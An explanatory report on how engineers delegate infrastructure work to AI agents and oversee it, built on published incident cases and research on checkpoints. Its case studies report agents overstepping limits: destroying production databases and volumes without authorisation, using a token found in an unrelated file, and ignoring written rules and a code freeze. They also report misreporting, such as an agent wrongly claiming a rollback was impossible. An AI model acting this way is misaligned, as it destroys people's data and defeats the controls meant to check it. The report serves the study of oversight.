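# Human oversight of AI agents in infrastructure operations, and responsibility for their mistakes

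## What does an engineer hand over when an AI agent operates infrastructure?

Infrastructure operations is the work of keeping online services running, such as a shop's website or a bank's app. Operations engineers look after the servers, databases, networks and cloud accounts behind these services. They install new versions of the software, add or remove machines, maintain databases and their backups, decide who may have access to what, and respond when an alert reports a fault. Many firms combine this job with software development and call it DevOps; others call it site reliability engineering. Companies now give part of this work to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a cloud provider's interface. Agents have already destroyed production data during routine jobs. Whether someone should have stopped the agent,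 and who is responsible for the loss, depends a good deal on what the engineer had handed over.

Much of the work happens on rented cloud infrastructure. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into provisioning (creating machines, networks and gateways and connecting them), updating what already exists, and monitoring. An engineer can click through the provider's web portal, type commands, write a program that uses the provider's software library, or edit files that describe the system. All four methods eventually produce requests to the provider to read, create, update or delete an object.

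Engineers call any alteration to a running system a change, whether it touches code, configuration, data or access rights. They usually try a change in staging, a copy kept for testing, before making it in production, the live systems and data that customers depend on. In the provider's interface, staging and production may differ in little more than a name. A request to delete a test database has the same form as a request to delete the customers' database, and a credential valid for both databases allows either request. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single command with the wrong scope can drop a database, delete a release tag or lock an account out, with no clean undo. An action that deletes or overwrites something in this way is called a destructive action.

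The effects of less drastic changes can spread too, because the parts of a service depend on one another. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on automated operations, traces an example. A company releases a new version of its payment service that keeps objects in memory without limit. Memory fills, the program stalls while it tries to free some, and payment calls slow down. The checkout service gets no timely answer and retries, which adds traffic and slows everything further, until customers abandon their orders. One release has then affected two services and the company's sales. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for how much of a system one action or failure can affect.

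### Infrastructure as code

Many teams write files that describe the system they want, such as three virtual machines on one network behind a firewall, and rarely make individual requests themselves. A tool works out which requests will turn the existing system into the described one. This practice is called infrastructure as code, and Yang and colleagues name HashiCorp's Terraform as the market-leading tool. Terraform keeps a record, called the state, of the real objects it manages. According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, when an engineer applies the files, Terraform creates objects that are in the files but not in the state, updates objects whose settings have changed, and destroys objects that are in the state but not in the files. When a limit on the provider's side prevents a setting from being changed in place, Terraform destroys the object and builds a new one.

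Deletion is therefore a normal outcome of a run in which nothing malfunctions. Removing an object's description from a file is a request to destroy the object. Edits that look minor can have a similar effect. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, switching a virtual machine from the "standard" to the "spot" type takes one changed value in the file, but the old machine has to be destroyed and replaced with a new one. Yang and colleagues warn that users may wrongly expect the switch to happen live. HashiCorp provides a setting, `prevent_destroy`, that makes Terraform reject any plan to destroy the object it protects. But the setting is part of the object's description, so if someone deletes that description, Terraform will still destroy the object.

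### One small task, step by step

The agents that Ji and colleagues studied work in a loop. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to some interface. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs it and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and proposes the next step, and the loop repeats until the model stops.

Suppose an engineer on call for the payment service types, "Payments are timing out in production. Get the service healthy again." This person is the delegating engineer, who gives the agent an operational task and the access to carry it out. The harness passes the message to the model along with a list of available tools. The model has no data from the system yet, so a sensible first output is a request to read something, perhaps the status of the payment processes. The harness runs the query and adds the result to the conversation. The processes are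 close to their memory limit. A second query, for recent deployments, shows that a new version went out that morning.

The model now has to choose between restarting the service, giving it more memory, and returning to the previous version. Suppose it chooses the restart and issues a command that names the service and the environment. Depending on its settings, the harness either runs the command at once or first shows the engineer a permission prompt, a request to approve that one action. The tool returns a success message, memory use drops, and payments speed up.

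An agent that stops here will report that it has fixed the problem, and for about an hour it will seem to be right. But the faulty release is still in place and memory is filling again. Zhao and colleagues point out that a successful reply from a tool does not show that the service has recovered. In their example, recovery requires the company to roll back the release and then confirm that response times and the queues behind the service have returned to an acceptable level. An agent that checks memory a few more times may notice that it is still filling and turn to the release, but whether it does depends on the next step the model chooses.

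Operations teams have long written scripts that, for example, restart a process if its health check fails three times. The author of such a script picks the condition, the action and the target beforehand, and a colleague can read all of it before it runs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent as choosing its actions at runtime from inputs the developer never saw. A line in a log file can change what it does next. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, draws a similar distinction between workflows, in which models and tools follow predefined code paths, and agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. Scripts also go wrong, sometimes badly, but the mistake is in the text, where a reviewer can find it. A reviewer can inspect an agent's instruction and access in advance, but not its actions, because the agent has not chosen them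 yet.

The agent also has to fill in whatever the instruction leaves out, and Ji and colleagues measured how often agents overstep when they do. They built 69 routine tasks, such as deleting stale branches of code or rolling back a staging release, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they name the object ("the old one" might fit several), and whether the action affects a contained resource or a shared one where a mistake would spread. The agents worked in isolated test environments with confirmation switched off. Across five combinations of agent and model, in between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, it changed the wrong object, did more than the task required, or both. Agents changed the wrong object mainly because the instruction named it vaguely. They were only slightly less ready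 to act when there were signs that a mistake would spread.

Most of those instructions were deliberately vague, so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents err on the instructions engineers actually write. They are better evidence that agents mostly guess when an instruction leaves something out, whereas a human colleague would often ask.

### Where the agent's access comes from

These commands require credentials, and an agent can get credentials in several ways. The simplest is to run in the engineer's terminal under the engineer's role, which lets the agent delete anything the engineer can. The agent may also use a token, a string of characters that grants access to whoever presents it, that someone saved in a file. Agents read files as part of their work, so they can find tokens that were saved for another purpose.

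The third possibility is to give the agent its own identity. Companies already do this for programs through "service accounts", and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sharply criticizes the usual practice: developers create long-lived credentials, embed them in configuration and attach standing permissions that nobody reviews. Treating an agent as one more service account repeats those faults in a program that chooses its own actions and can delegate to other agents. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes identities by how long and how widely they apply. A user-level identity ties every action to a human, an agent-level identity belongs to one agent, and a task-level identity lasts only for a single task or session. A task-level identity comes closest to least privilege, the rule that a person or program should have only the access its task requires.

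*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a design in which each operation carries the delegating engineer's token, the agent's own identity and a note of the incident that prompted the work. The agent may do only what all three allow. If the engineer can delete databases but the agent's role covers only restarts, the agent cannot delete them. The design also records who delegated the task and which agent acted. If a log shows only the engineer's name, a reader cannot tell whether the engineer or an agent issued the command.

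### Diagnosis, remedy and execution

Getting the payment service healthy involved three tasks: finding out what was wrong, deciding what to do about it, and doing it. An engineer can delegate only the diagnosis, both the diagnosis and the choice of remedy, or all three tasks. Zhao and colleagues grade systems along roughly these lines, by the strongest thing a system does without a new human decision.

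| Level | What the system does | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Scores or ranks the data it receives | Interpreting the result and acting on it |
| L1, copilot | Retrieves records, explains, recommends | Selecting the evidence, carrying out every action |
| L2, read-only investigator | Chooses its own queries and follows them up | Approving the conclusion and every change |
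| L3, supervised operator | Prepares or runs a limited action after approval | Authorising that action |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Investigates and runs reversible actions of pre-approved kinds | Setting the policy, reviewing exceptions |

The survey places 22 systems built on language models on this scale, based on what their evaluators tested. Fourteen are copilots, six are read-only investigators, none are at L3, and two, Nissist and STRATUS, are at L4. Nissist's developers tried it out with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS can roll back its own changes, and researchers have evaluated it only in test environments. There is no controlled comparison of outcomes in production for either system.

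Commercial practice may well be ahead of the published research. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for operations agents, lists coding agents that people point at server clusters among the systems already deployed, along with products from Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. A coding agent with a command line is not limited to the separate steps in the table unless someone restricts it. It can use the same tool to read a log and to delete the database the log describes. *AOI* (2026), which proposes an agent system for cloud diagnosis, criticizes standard automation for often combining read and write access, although operational rules require keeping them separate. An engineer who believes they have asked only for a diagnosis may have given the agent enough access to do all three jobs.

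Engineers who let an agent diagnose a fault but keep control of executing the fix also have less control than it seems. If the agent identifies the wrong component as the cause, its remedy will address the wrong problem, and the engineer approving it can notice only by redoing some of the diagnosis.

### How far delegation has gone

TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which Omdia asked 400 IT and cybersecurity professionals in North America where they were using, piloting or planning to use AI agents. IT operations came first at 81%, ahead of data analytics or business intelligence at 62%. These figures count plans and pilots as well as actual use, so the 81% measures interest more than how much work engineers have handed over to agents.

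Bob Laliberte, an analyst at theCUBE Research, asked 330 IT professionals how they used AI in networking decisions. Just 1.2% used it only for alerts and 10% only for recommendations, while 60% took recommendations and triggered the automation by hand, and 28.5% allowed autonomous actions. Laliberte said that the split in earlier rounds was usually about 20% for alerts, 60% for recommendations and 20% for autonomous actions. He did not mention manually triggered automation as a separate answer in those rounds, so the figures for recommendations are hard to compare over time. The rise in autonomous actions, from about 20% to 28.5%, is a safer comparison. When asked for the biggest barrier to autonomous action, 59.7% chose "trust or time to validate and be comfortable with the technology".

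Other figures are higher or lower, depending on who runs the survey and what it asks. Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026), a preview of a survey with 1,396 respondents, reports that 51% of organisations that use AI have agentic AI in production for network operations, and that 24% endorse full autonomy with no human oversight. ITmedia's *ネットワーク運用、AIにどこまで任せる？* (2026) describes the full report from September, for which Omdia surveyed 1,000 decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees. About half had agents that carry out operations in production. Cisco has an interest in the result because it sells products for agentic network operations, but its respondents still wanted approval gates and a way to override the agent.

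Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) reports that 77% of respondents to an October survey said their organisation hesitates to let AI make an operational decision without human approval, but it gives no sample size. This is compatible with Cisco's findings, because a company can run one agent in production, which is enough to count in Cisco's survey, and still require human approval for most of what that agent does. Answers also depend on the respondent's role. In the October survey, the technical specialists who deploy and run these systems favoured supervision more than business and IT leaders did, and Cisco's respondents were decision-makers.

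Of these surveys, theCUBE's comes closest to separating the three jobs, at least for networks. Its largest group of respondents lets software recommend and carry out the fix, but a person decides whether to start.

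## What happened when agents damaged production systems?

Five cases between July 2025 and April 2026 show how delegating operations work to agents can go wrong. In three of them, an agent deleted production data, and the person using it publicly described what happened. The other two happened inside Amazon, and most of the public detail about them comes from unnamed employees and leaked documents. Amazon disputes much of it. In each case there was, or should have been, a checkpoint where a person or program could hold, inspect or stop the agent's work before it continued.

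### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering. He described the incident almost hour by hour in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), which he published as alexeyondata.

Grigorev asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud. He already used Terraform to manage the DataTalks.Club course platform, and he added the new site to that setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, by his own estimate. Claude Code had recommended keeping the two separate. Because he overruled it, an agent working on a small website could also change the live course platform, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

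He let the agent run both `terraform plan`, which lists the changes Terraform would make, and `terraform apply`, which makes them. Ordinarily a person checks that list and approves the changes before Terraform makes them, but an auto-approve option skips the approval.

Claude Code started deploying at about 10 p.m. on 26 February. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and Terraform's state file, which records existing resources, was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform began creating everything from scratch. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, thought it made no sense and stopped the run. By then Terraform had created some duplicates.

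Grigorev asked the agent to find the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive of the old Terraform folder, including its state file, and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev did not notice. It then reported that it could not finish the deletion as it had begun and would run `terraform destroy` instead, saying this would be cleaner because Terraform had created the resources. This seemed logical to him, so he did not stop it.

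`terraform destroy` removes whatever the state file lists. The argument would have been sound for the state file Grigorev had in mind, but the file now listed the course platform. At about 11 p.m., the database, private network, server cluster and load balancers disappeared, along with the nightly automatic database snapshots he had been counting on as his backup.

Around midnight he upgraded to a faster tier of Amazon support, which adds about 10% to his cloud bill. Support staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his account, and they restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. Without that snapshot, he writes, the records of the older courses would have been lost permanently.

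Grigorev says the incident was his fault because he treated planning, applying and destroying as work he could delegate, which removed the last safety layer. Inexperience does not explain the mistake, since he says in the Rootly interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he teaches Terraform and knows this project well enough to change it if woken at night. He now lets the agent produce a plan, reads it himself and runs every command by hand. His account has no independent confirmation, but he has no apparent reason to invent the fact that he ignored good advice.

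### PocketOS, April 2026

Grigorev knew that his agent had access to production, but Jer Crane believed that his was working in staging. Crane founded PocketOS, a small company whose software lets car rental firms manage their reservations, payments and vehicles. He writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026) that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page dates the deletion of PocketOS's production data to 24 April.

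The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume (the storage where a service keeps its data) at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token to do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it allowed any operation in Railway's programming interface (API), including deleting production volumes. Crane says that Railway did not warn him of this when he created the token and that he would never have stored it had he known.

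Several safeguards might have stopped the agent. The project's written rules and Cursor's standing instructions prohibited it from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Cursor also advertises guardrails in its documentation that can block commands that would alter or destroy production environments. Railway's web dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours in case customers changed their minds. But the agent used the API, which deleted volumes immediately and required no confirmation.

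One request deleted the volume in nine seconds, by Crane's count. Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so the request deleted them too. Railway's documentation mentioned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, though Crane calls the sentence buried. PocketOS's most recent other copy was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He published his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Tom's Hardware later reported that the data was recovered, so the three months of missing reservations in Crane's post were the loss as it stood that weekend, not the final loss.

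Crane also asked the agent why it had done this. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the environments shared the volume. Crane presents this reply as a confession, but it is weaker evidence than that word suggests. A language model asked such a question generates a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, which may not match what produced the earlier step. A wrong guess about scope would fit the guessing that Ji and colleagues measured. The request that the agent sent to Railway is much stronger evidence because it specifies the operation and the volume.

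Crane and Railway agree on nearly all the facts but differ on how to describe the interface that allowed the deletion. Crane holds both Cursor and Railway responsible, and he thinks Railway's failures are arguably worse because they are built into the platform and affect all its customers. He reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, explains that the API did what it had always done. When an authenticated caller requests an operation, the API runs it. Automated deployment scripts rely on this, and the agent got the same response a script would have.

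Railway still changed the API so that deletions made through it are also reversible for 48 hours. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) gives an agent's deletion of a production database as the reason. Tom's Hardware reads the blog post as an admission of some culpability. That may go too far, since a company can improve a product without conceding that the old version was defective, but the change does confirm Crane's description of how the API used to work.

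Crane's post contains no reply from Cursor about this deletion, but Crane cites an earlier incident, from December 2025, in which a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode. This setting is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves. In that incident, the user told the agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. Crane leaves the question of Anthropic's responsibility for the model to a later post.

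### Replit, July 2025

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* (2026) briefly mentions an earlier case of written rules like PocketOS's. On Replit, people build and host applications by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent part of July 2025 building an application there and posted about it on X almost daily.

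Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, by telling the agent in the conversation to change nothing without his permission. The agent still had access to the live database, and Replit did not then automatically keep a separate copy for development. By Lemkin's account, the agent ran a database command during the freeze and wiped records on about 1,200 executives and roughly as many companies. It then told him he could not roll the database back, but he tried anyway and the rollback worked.

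Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion, called it unacceptable, and said it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. The details of what the agent did and said, however, come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots.

Companies usually enforce a code freeze, for example with a deployment system that rejects new versions until the freeze ends. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to a language model that could still write to the database.

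### Amazon Web Services, December 2025

Nobody with direct knowledge of the Amazon cases has published a full account under their own name. In *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported for the Financial Times that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption to one system in mid-December after engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes. The article relies on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the agent decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

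A senior AWS employee said the engineers let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". The report does not identify the issue. Employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. A second person would normally have to approve such changes, but the engineers did not require that approval.

Deleting and rebuilding is routine in cloud infrastructure. Hardly anyone would notice it in a staging environment, but in production it can leave customers without service until the rebuild is finished.

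Amazon published a rebuttal on 20 February 2026, the day after the story appeared. It confirmed the interruption but said it affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. The company had told the Financial Times that the region was in mainland China. Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about the interruption and that its computing, storage and database services kept running. It attributed the interruption to "user error" in the form of a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization by default before taking any action, and that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected.

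Much of this is compatible with what the employees said. An overly broad role explains why a deletion was possible, but not why the agent took that step. TechTarget notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. Amazon's statement also doesn't specify whether a permission prompt appeared. The engineer may have switched the prompts off or may have approved one, which would be quite different failures of human oversight. Amazon doesn't identify who configured the role either, so "user error" could refer to the engineer who ran Kiro or to whoever set up the permissions.

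Amazon said it had since introduced safeguards, including staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack noted that the statement did not define "peer" or make clear whether the rule covers access by an agent. If peer review became mandatory only after the incident, a person could evidently reach this part of production without it in December, whatever the normal practice was.

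The same report described an earlier disruption that, according to three employees, involved Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant that Amazon's engineers used before Kiro. Employees said that here too the engineers had not needed a second person's approval. There is no public description of the task, the action or the length of the disruption. Amazon's account of this incident shifted somewhat. It first told the Financial Times that both incidents were user error and that this one had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Its rebuttal then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. In these statements, Amazon disputed which part of the company had the incident but did not deny that it happened.

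Employees told Rosner-Uddin that Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding tasks at least once a week and tracked adoption closely, which matters for judging the engineers.

### Amazon's retail site, March 2026

Two weeks later, Amazon's shopping website and app had several outages in about a week. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* (2026) quoted a briefing note for an internal meeting about them. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which the company had not yet fully established best practices and safeguards.

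In a public reply, Amazon acknowledged AI involvement in only one of the recent incidents, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI, and that its systems had let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon has not published what the engineer was trying to do or what change resulted from the advice.

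If this account is right, the tool read documents and made a recommendation, which is a copilot's role on the scale that Zhao and colleagues use. The engineer had the access and took the action. The checkpoint was the engineer's judgement of the advice, and it failed. Whether anyone else reviewed the change is not public.

The size of the loss depends on which outage this was. NDTV, citing Business Insider's report on internal documents, describes two. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, with about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's Q assistant was one of the triggers. On 5 March, a production change that had skipped the formal documentation and approval process led to 6.3 million lost orders. Amazon attributed an outage of nearly six hours that month to an erroneous software deployment, and the dates suggest that this was the second one. If only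 one incident involved AI, as Amazon says, and Business Insider is right about Q, then the incident with the outdated wiki was the smaller outage on 2 March, and the larger loss came from people skipping their own procedure.

The Financial Times also reported that, according to the briefing note by senior vice-president Dave Treadwell, a new rule requires a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change by junior and mid-level engineers. Fortune (2026) described this as one of the guardrails the meeting was to put in place. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* (2026) treated the rule as already in force, and said that code review was standard at Amazon but a separate approval for AI output was new. In its reply, Amazon denied that it had "introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools".

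Business Insider obtained documents that, according to NDTV, describe a different set of measures. Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Two people must review an engineer's work before a change, and the engineer must use an internal tool for documentation and approval. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". These requirements apply whether or not the engineer used AI, so Amazon could impose them and still truthfully deny introducing a rule for engineers working with AI tools.

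That reading does not account for the sign-off rule, which the Financial Times says applies specifically to AI-assisted changes. Treadwell may have proposed the rule and the company dropped it, the rule may have restated what some teams already did, or the newspaper may have misread the note. Amazon says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions. The public record does not show whether the rule ever took effect, and whether such a rule would make changes safer is a separate question.

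The cause is also disputed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the Financial Times' finding that someone removed the reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from the document before the meeting. The newspaper had seen both versions. The deletion might have corrected a mistake or softened an embarrassing admission. Some engineers instead blamed job cuts, which they told the newspaper had left their units with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon also disputes that explanation.

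### What became of each checkpoint

In the table, "absent" means there was no checkpoint before the agent's action. "Bypassed" means a checkpoint existed, but the agent or the engineer went around it. "Passed" means a person considered the step and allowed it.

| Case | Checkpoint | What became of it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | Reading and confirming Terraform's plan | Bypassed by automatic approval | Grigorev's own account |
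| DataTalks.Club | Grigorev watching the agent's output | Passed: he read that it would run `terraform destroy` and let it | Grigorev's own account |
| PocketOS | Written rules against destructive commands | Bypassed | Crane |
| PocketOS | Confirmation or delay in Railway's API | Absent | Crane and Abdelwahab agree |
| Replit | Code freeze stated in the conversation | Bypassed | Lemkin; Masad confirmed the deletion |
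| AWS, Kiro | Approval by a second person | Bypassed | Unnamed employees; Amazon made peer review mandatory afterwards |
| AWS, Kiro | Kiro's permission prompt | Unknown | The Stack quotes Amazon on the default only |
| Amazon, Q Developer | Approval by a second person | Bypassed | Unnamed employees |
| Amazon retail | The engineer's judgement of the advice | Passed | Amazon |

A person clearly considered the step beforehand in only two of these rows, and both times the tool's explanation seemed reasonable. Two cases are too few to say much about how well people review. A list of incidents also leaves out most cases in which a checkpoint worked, because engineers rarely write publicly about actions they refused to approve. Grigorev's first intervention, when he stopped Terraform from building a second copy of everything, is public only because a disaster followed an hour later.

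These cases cannot show how often agents cause damage, because none of the accounts includes the number of changes that agents made without trouble. The failure rate per agent-made change is therefore unknown, and agents cannot be compared with engineers doing similar work. Suppose a company makes 100,000 changes in a year, a third of them through agents, and the agents cause two outages. The agents did better than people if people caused ten outages with the other two thirds, but much worse if people caused only one. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but Rosner-Uddin's report includes no figures that would let an outsider check.

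Routine changes also bring down large systems with no agent involved. *When nobody checks the work* (Roda, 2026) describes two failures in the same week of November 2026. On 12 November, Microsoft's cloud office services went down worldwide for about a day. Microsoft had not published its full report when Roda wrote, but its early explanation was that a network capacity upgrade had introduced a fault that stayed hidden until a later network change exposed it. The company said AI agents were not involved. The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped every departing flight in the country for more than four hours. A contractor had been replacing copper lines with fibre at a remote site when a router began flooding others in the air traffic control network with data. The FAA had extended a new AI planning system to the whole country three days earlier, but officials did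 not link the outage to it.

Both failures disrupted far more people than any of the agents' deletions. The FAA's backup communications ran on the same network as its main ones, much as PocketOS's backups sat in the volume they were supposed to protect.

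## How do oversight checkpoints work, and what can each one catch?

An engineer who delegates a task to an agent can use six checkpoints: setting the task and its limits, approving a plan, approving single actions, having a colleague review the change, watching the agent work, and inspecting the result. Teams combine these in different ways. With a human in the loop, the agent needs a person's approval to pass certain points. With a human on the loop, it proceeds by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed form, in which the agent runs freely until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, makes it stop and ask.

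An invented example helps to compare the checkpoints. An online shop keeps its orders in a database called `orders-prod` on Amazon's cloud and manages it with Terraform. One Sunday evening, a database upgrade from version 14 to version 16 fails, though the shop still runs on the old version. The engineer on call asks an agent to repair the upgrade. The agent finds that the shop's rules require encrypted storage for version 16. The existing database is unencrypted and can't be encrypted in place, so the agent proposes to replace it with a new, encrypted one and load the previous night's automatic backup into that.

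The proposal has two faults. Last night's backup contains none of Sunday's orders. Worse, deleting a database in this shop's account also deletes its automatic backups, as happened at DataTalks.Club, so the backup will be gone when the agent tries to load it.

### Setting the task and its limits

At the start, the engineer sees only her own instruction and the access that goes with it. She has plenty of time because the shop is still selling. She writes, "The upgrade of orders-prod to version 16 failed. Please repair it."

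She has named the target exactly, but that does not help here, because the database she named is the one the agent will destroy. Exact naming does help a good deal in general. In tests by Ji and colleagues, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs when the instruction identified one unique object, and in only 8.6% when it used the vaguest reference.

She could also give the agent written rules that it must preserve every order now in the database and ask before it deletes or replaces anything. Written rules failed at PocketOS and Replit, but they are still worth writing. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave three models explicit policies on when to act and when to ask. The models scored between 97.3% and 100% on balanced accuracy, which weights both kinds of case equally. The test cases were short and synthetic, with much less to distract a model than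 an hour of log files.

Limiting the agent's access is safer than limiting its instructions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests authorising work in stages, so that the agent first gets just enough access to explore and then requests any further access separately. Finding out why an upgrade failed mostly requires read access. If the engineer grants only that access, the agent cannot destroy the database until she grants more, but she cannot yet see what the remedy will be.

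### Approving a plan

Having read the logs and the configuration, the agent presents this summary:

> 1. Change the configuration of orders-prod to version 16 with encrypted storage.
> 2. Recreate the database with the new settings.
> 3. Load the latest automatic backup.
> 4. Restart the order service and confirm that it connects.
>
> Expected downtime: 25 minutes.

Some products build in plan approval. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin stops for approval of its plan and again when it submits the finished code. Nothing has changed yet at the plan stage, so the engineer can take as long as she likes and can reject the whole approach. It is harder at any later checkpoint to ask whether replacing the database is a sensible way to repair an upgrade.

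Her difficulty is that the model under review wrote the summary. It contains what the model selected as relevant, and the model has no information that the backup will disappear. The agent also isn't restricted to the steps in the summary and may take different ones if it meets an obstacle.

A competent reviewer can still prevent the loss here with little effort. When she sees "recreate" next to a production database, she should ask when the last backup ran and where Amazon keeps it. Either answer would expose a fault. She could then tell the agent to build the new database beside the old one, copy the orders across, and compare the two before switching over. But "recreate" is also a common word in cloud work, and an engineer who reads it as a technical detail will see a tidy plan that includes a backup.

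### Approving single actions

The agent edits the configuration file and runs `terraform plan`. The output includes these lines:

```
# aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
    ~ engine_version    = "14.12" -> "16.4"
    ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true  # forces replacement

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The symbol `-/+` means that Terraform will destroy the existing object, then create a new one. The last line shows that one object will be destroyed. Neither line has information about orders, customers or backups, but an engineer who knows Terraform can tell from either that the existing database is about to be destroyed.

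The agent saves the plan in a file and asks to carry it out. The permission prompt looks like this:

```
The agent wants to run:
    terraform apply upgrade.tfplan
Purpose: bring orders-prod to version 16
[Allow once]   [Allow for this session]   [Deny]
```

The agent waits for as long as the engineer needs, and if she refuses, the command has no effect. But the command doesn't include the word "delete" or show how much it will change. The same command with a different file might only correct a label. To judge it, she has to scroll back to Terraform's output. She has also approved a dozen harmless requests this evening, and attention tends to decline after many of those, a problem known as approval fatigue.

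In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn that prompts can be too frequent, be too technical, or come after the meaningful decision. All three problems apply here. The engineer already accepted the replacement when she approved the plan, so the prompt now looks like a formality.

Designers try to cut the number of prompts without losing the important ones. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform where agents may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because such a write could change the agent's permissions, and before submitting any computing job. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* argues that one approval can cover several tool calls if they all carry out the same decision. Under that rule, the shop's engineer might never see this prompt,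 since her approval of the plan already covered recreating the database. With fewer prompts, the quality of the plan review would matter more.

Some developers review an agent's code more carefully than its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Respondents who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new versions) said they carelessly approved destructive commands and changes to production configuration less often. The sample is not representative and the answers are self-reported, but the results fit the example. The engineer would have something concrete to judge if the prompt displayed the "must be replaced" line. She can still prevent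 the loss at this prompt if she looks up what the file contains.

### Review by a colleague

In many setups, the command would now run, but here a deployment system holds every production change until a second engineer approves it. That engineer sees a diff with two altered lines, one for the version and one for encryption. If the team attaches Terraform's plan to the request, he sees that too.

Without the plan, the reviewer has almost no chance of catching the deletion, because the diff doesn't mention it and looks like an overdue upgrade combined with a security improvement. *TerraProbe* (2026), a study of repairs to Terraform files by language models, recommends requiring a plan for every repair that touches access rights or networks, rejecting any repair for which no plan can be produced, and having a person review changes to highly privileged resources even when automated checks pass.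 The example suggests adding databases to that list.

Even the full plan is incomplete, because Terraform hides most settings that a change does not alter. Suppose someone set this database years ago to skip the final copy Amazon can make before a deletion. That setting would appear in neither the diff nor the visible part of the plan. The colleague also hasn't followed the conversation, so he doesn't know that the agent is relying on last night's backup.

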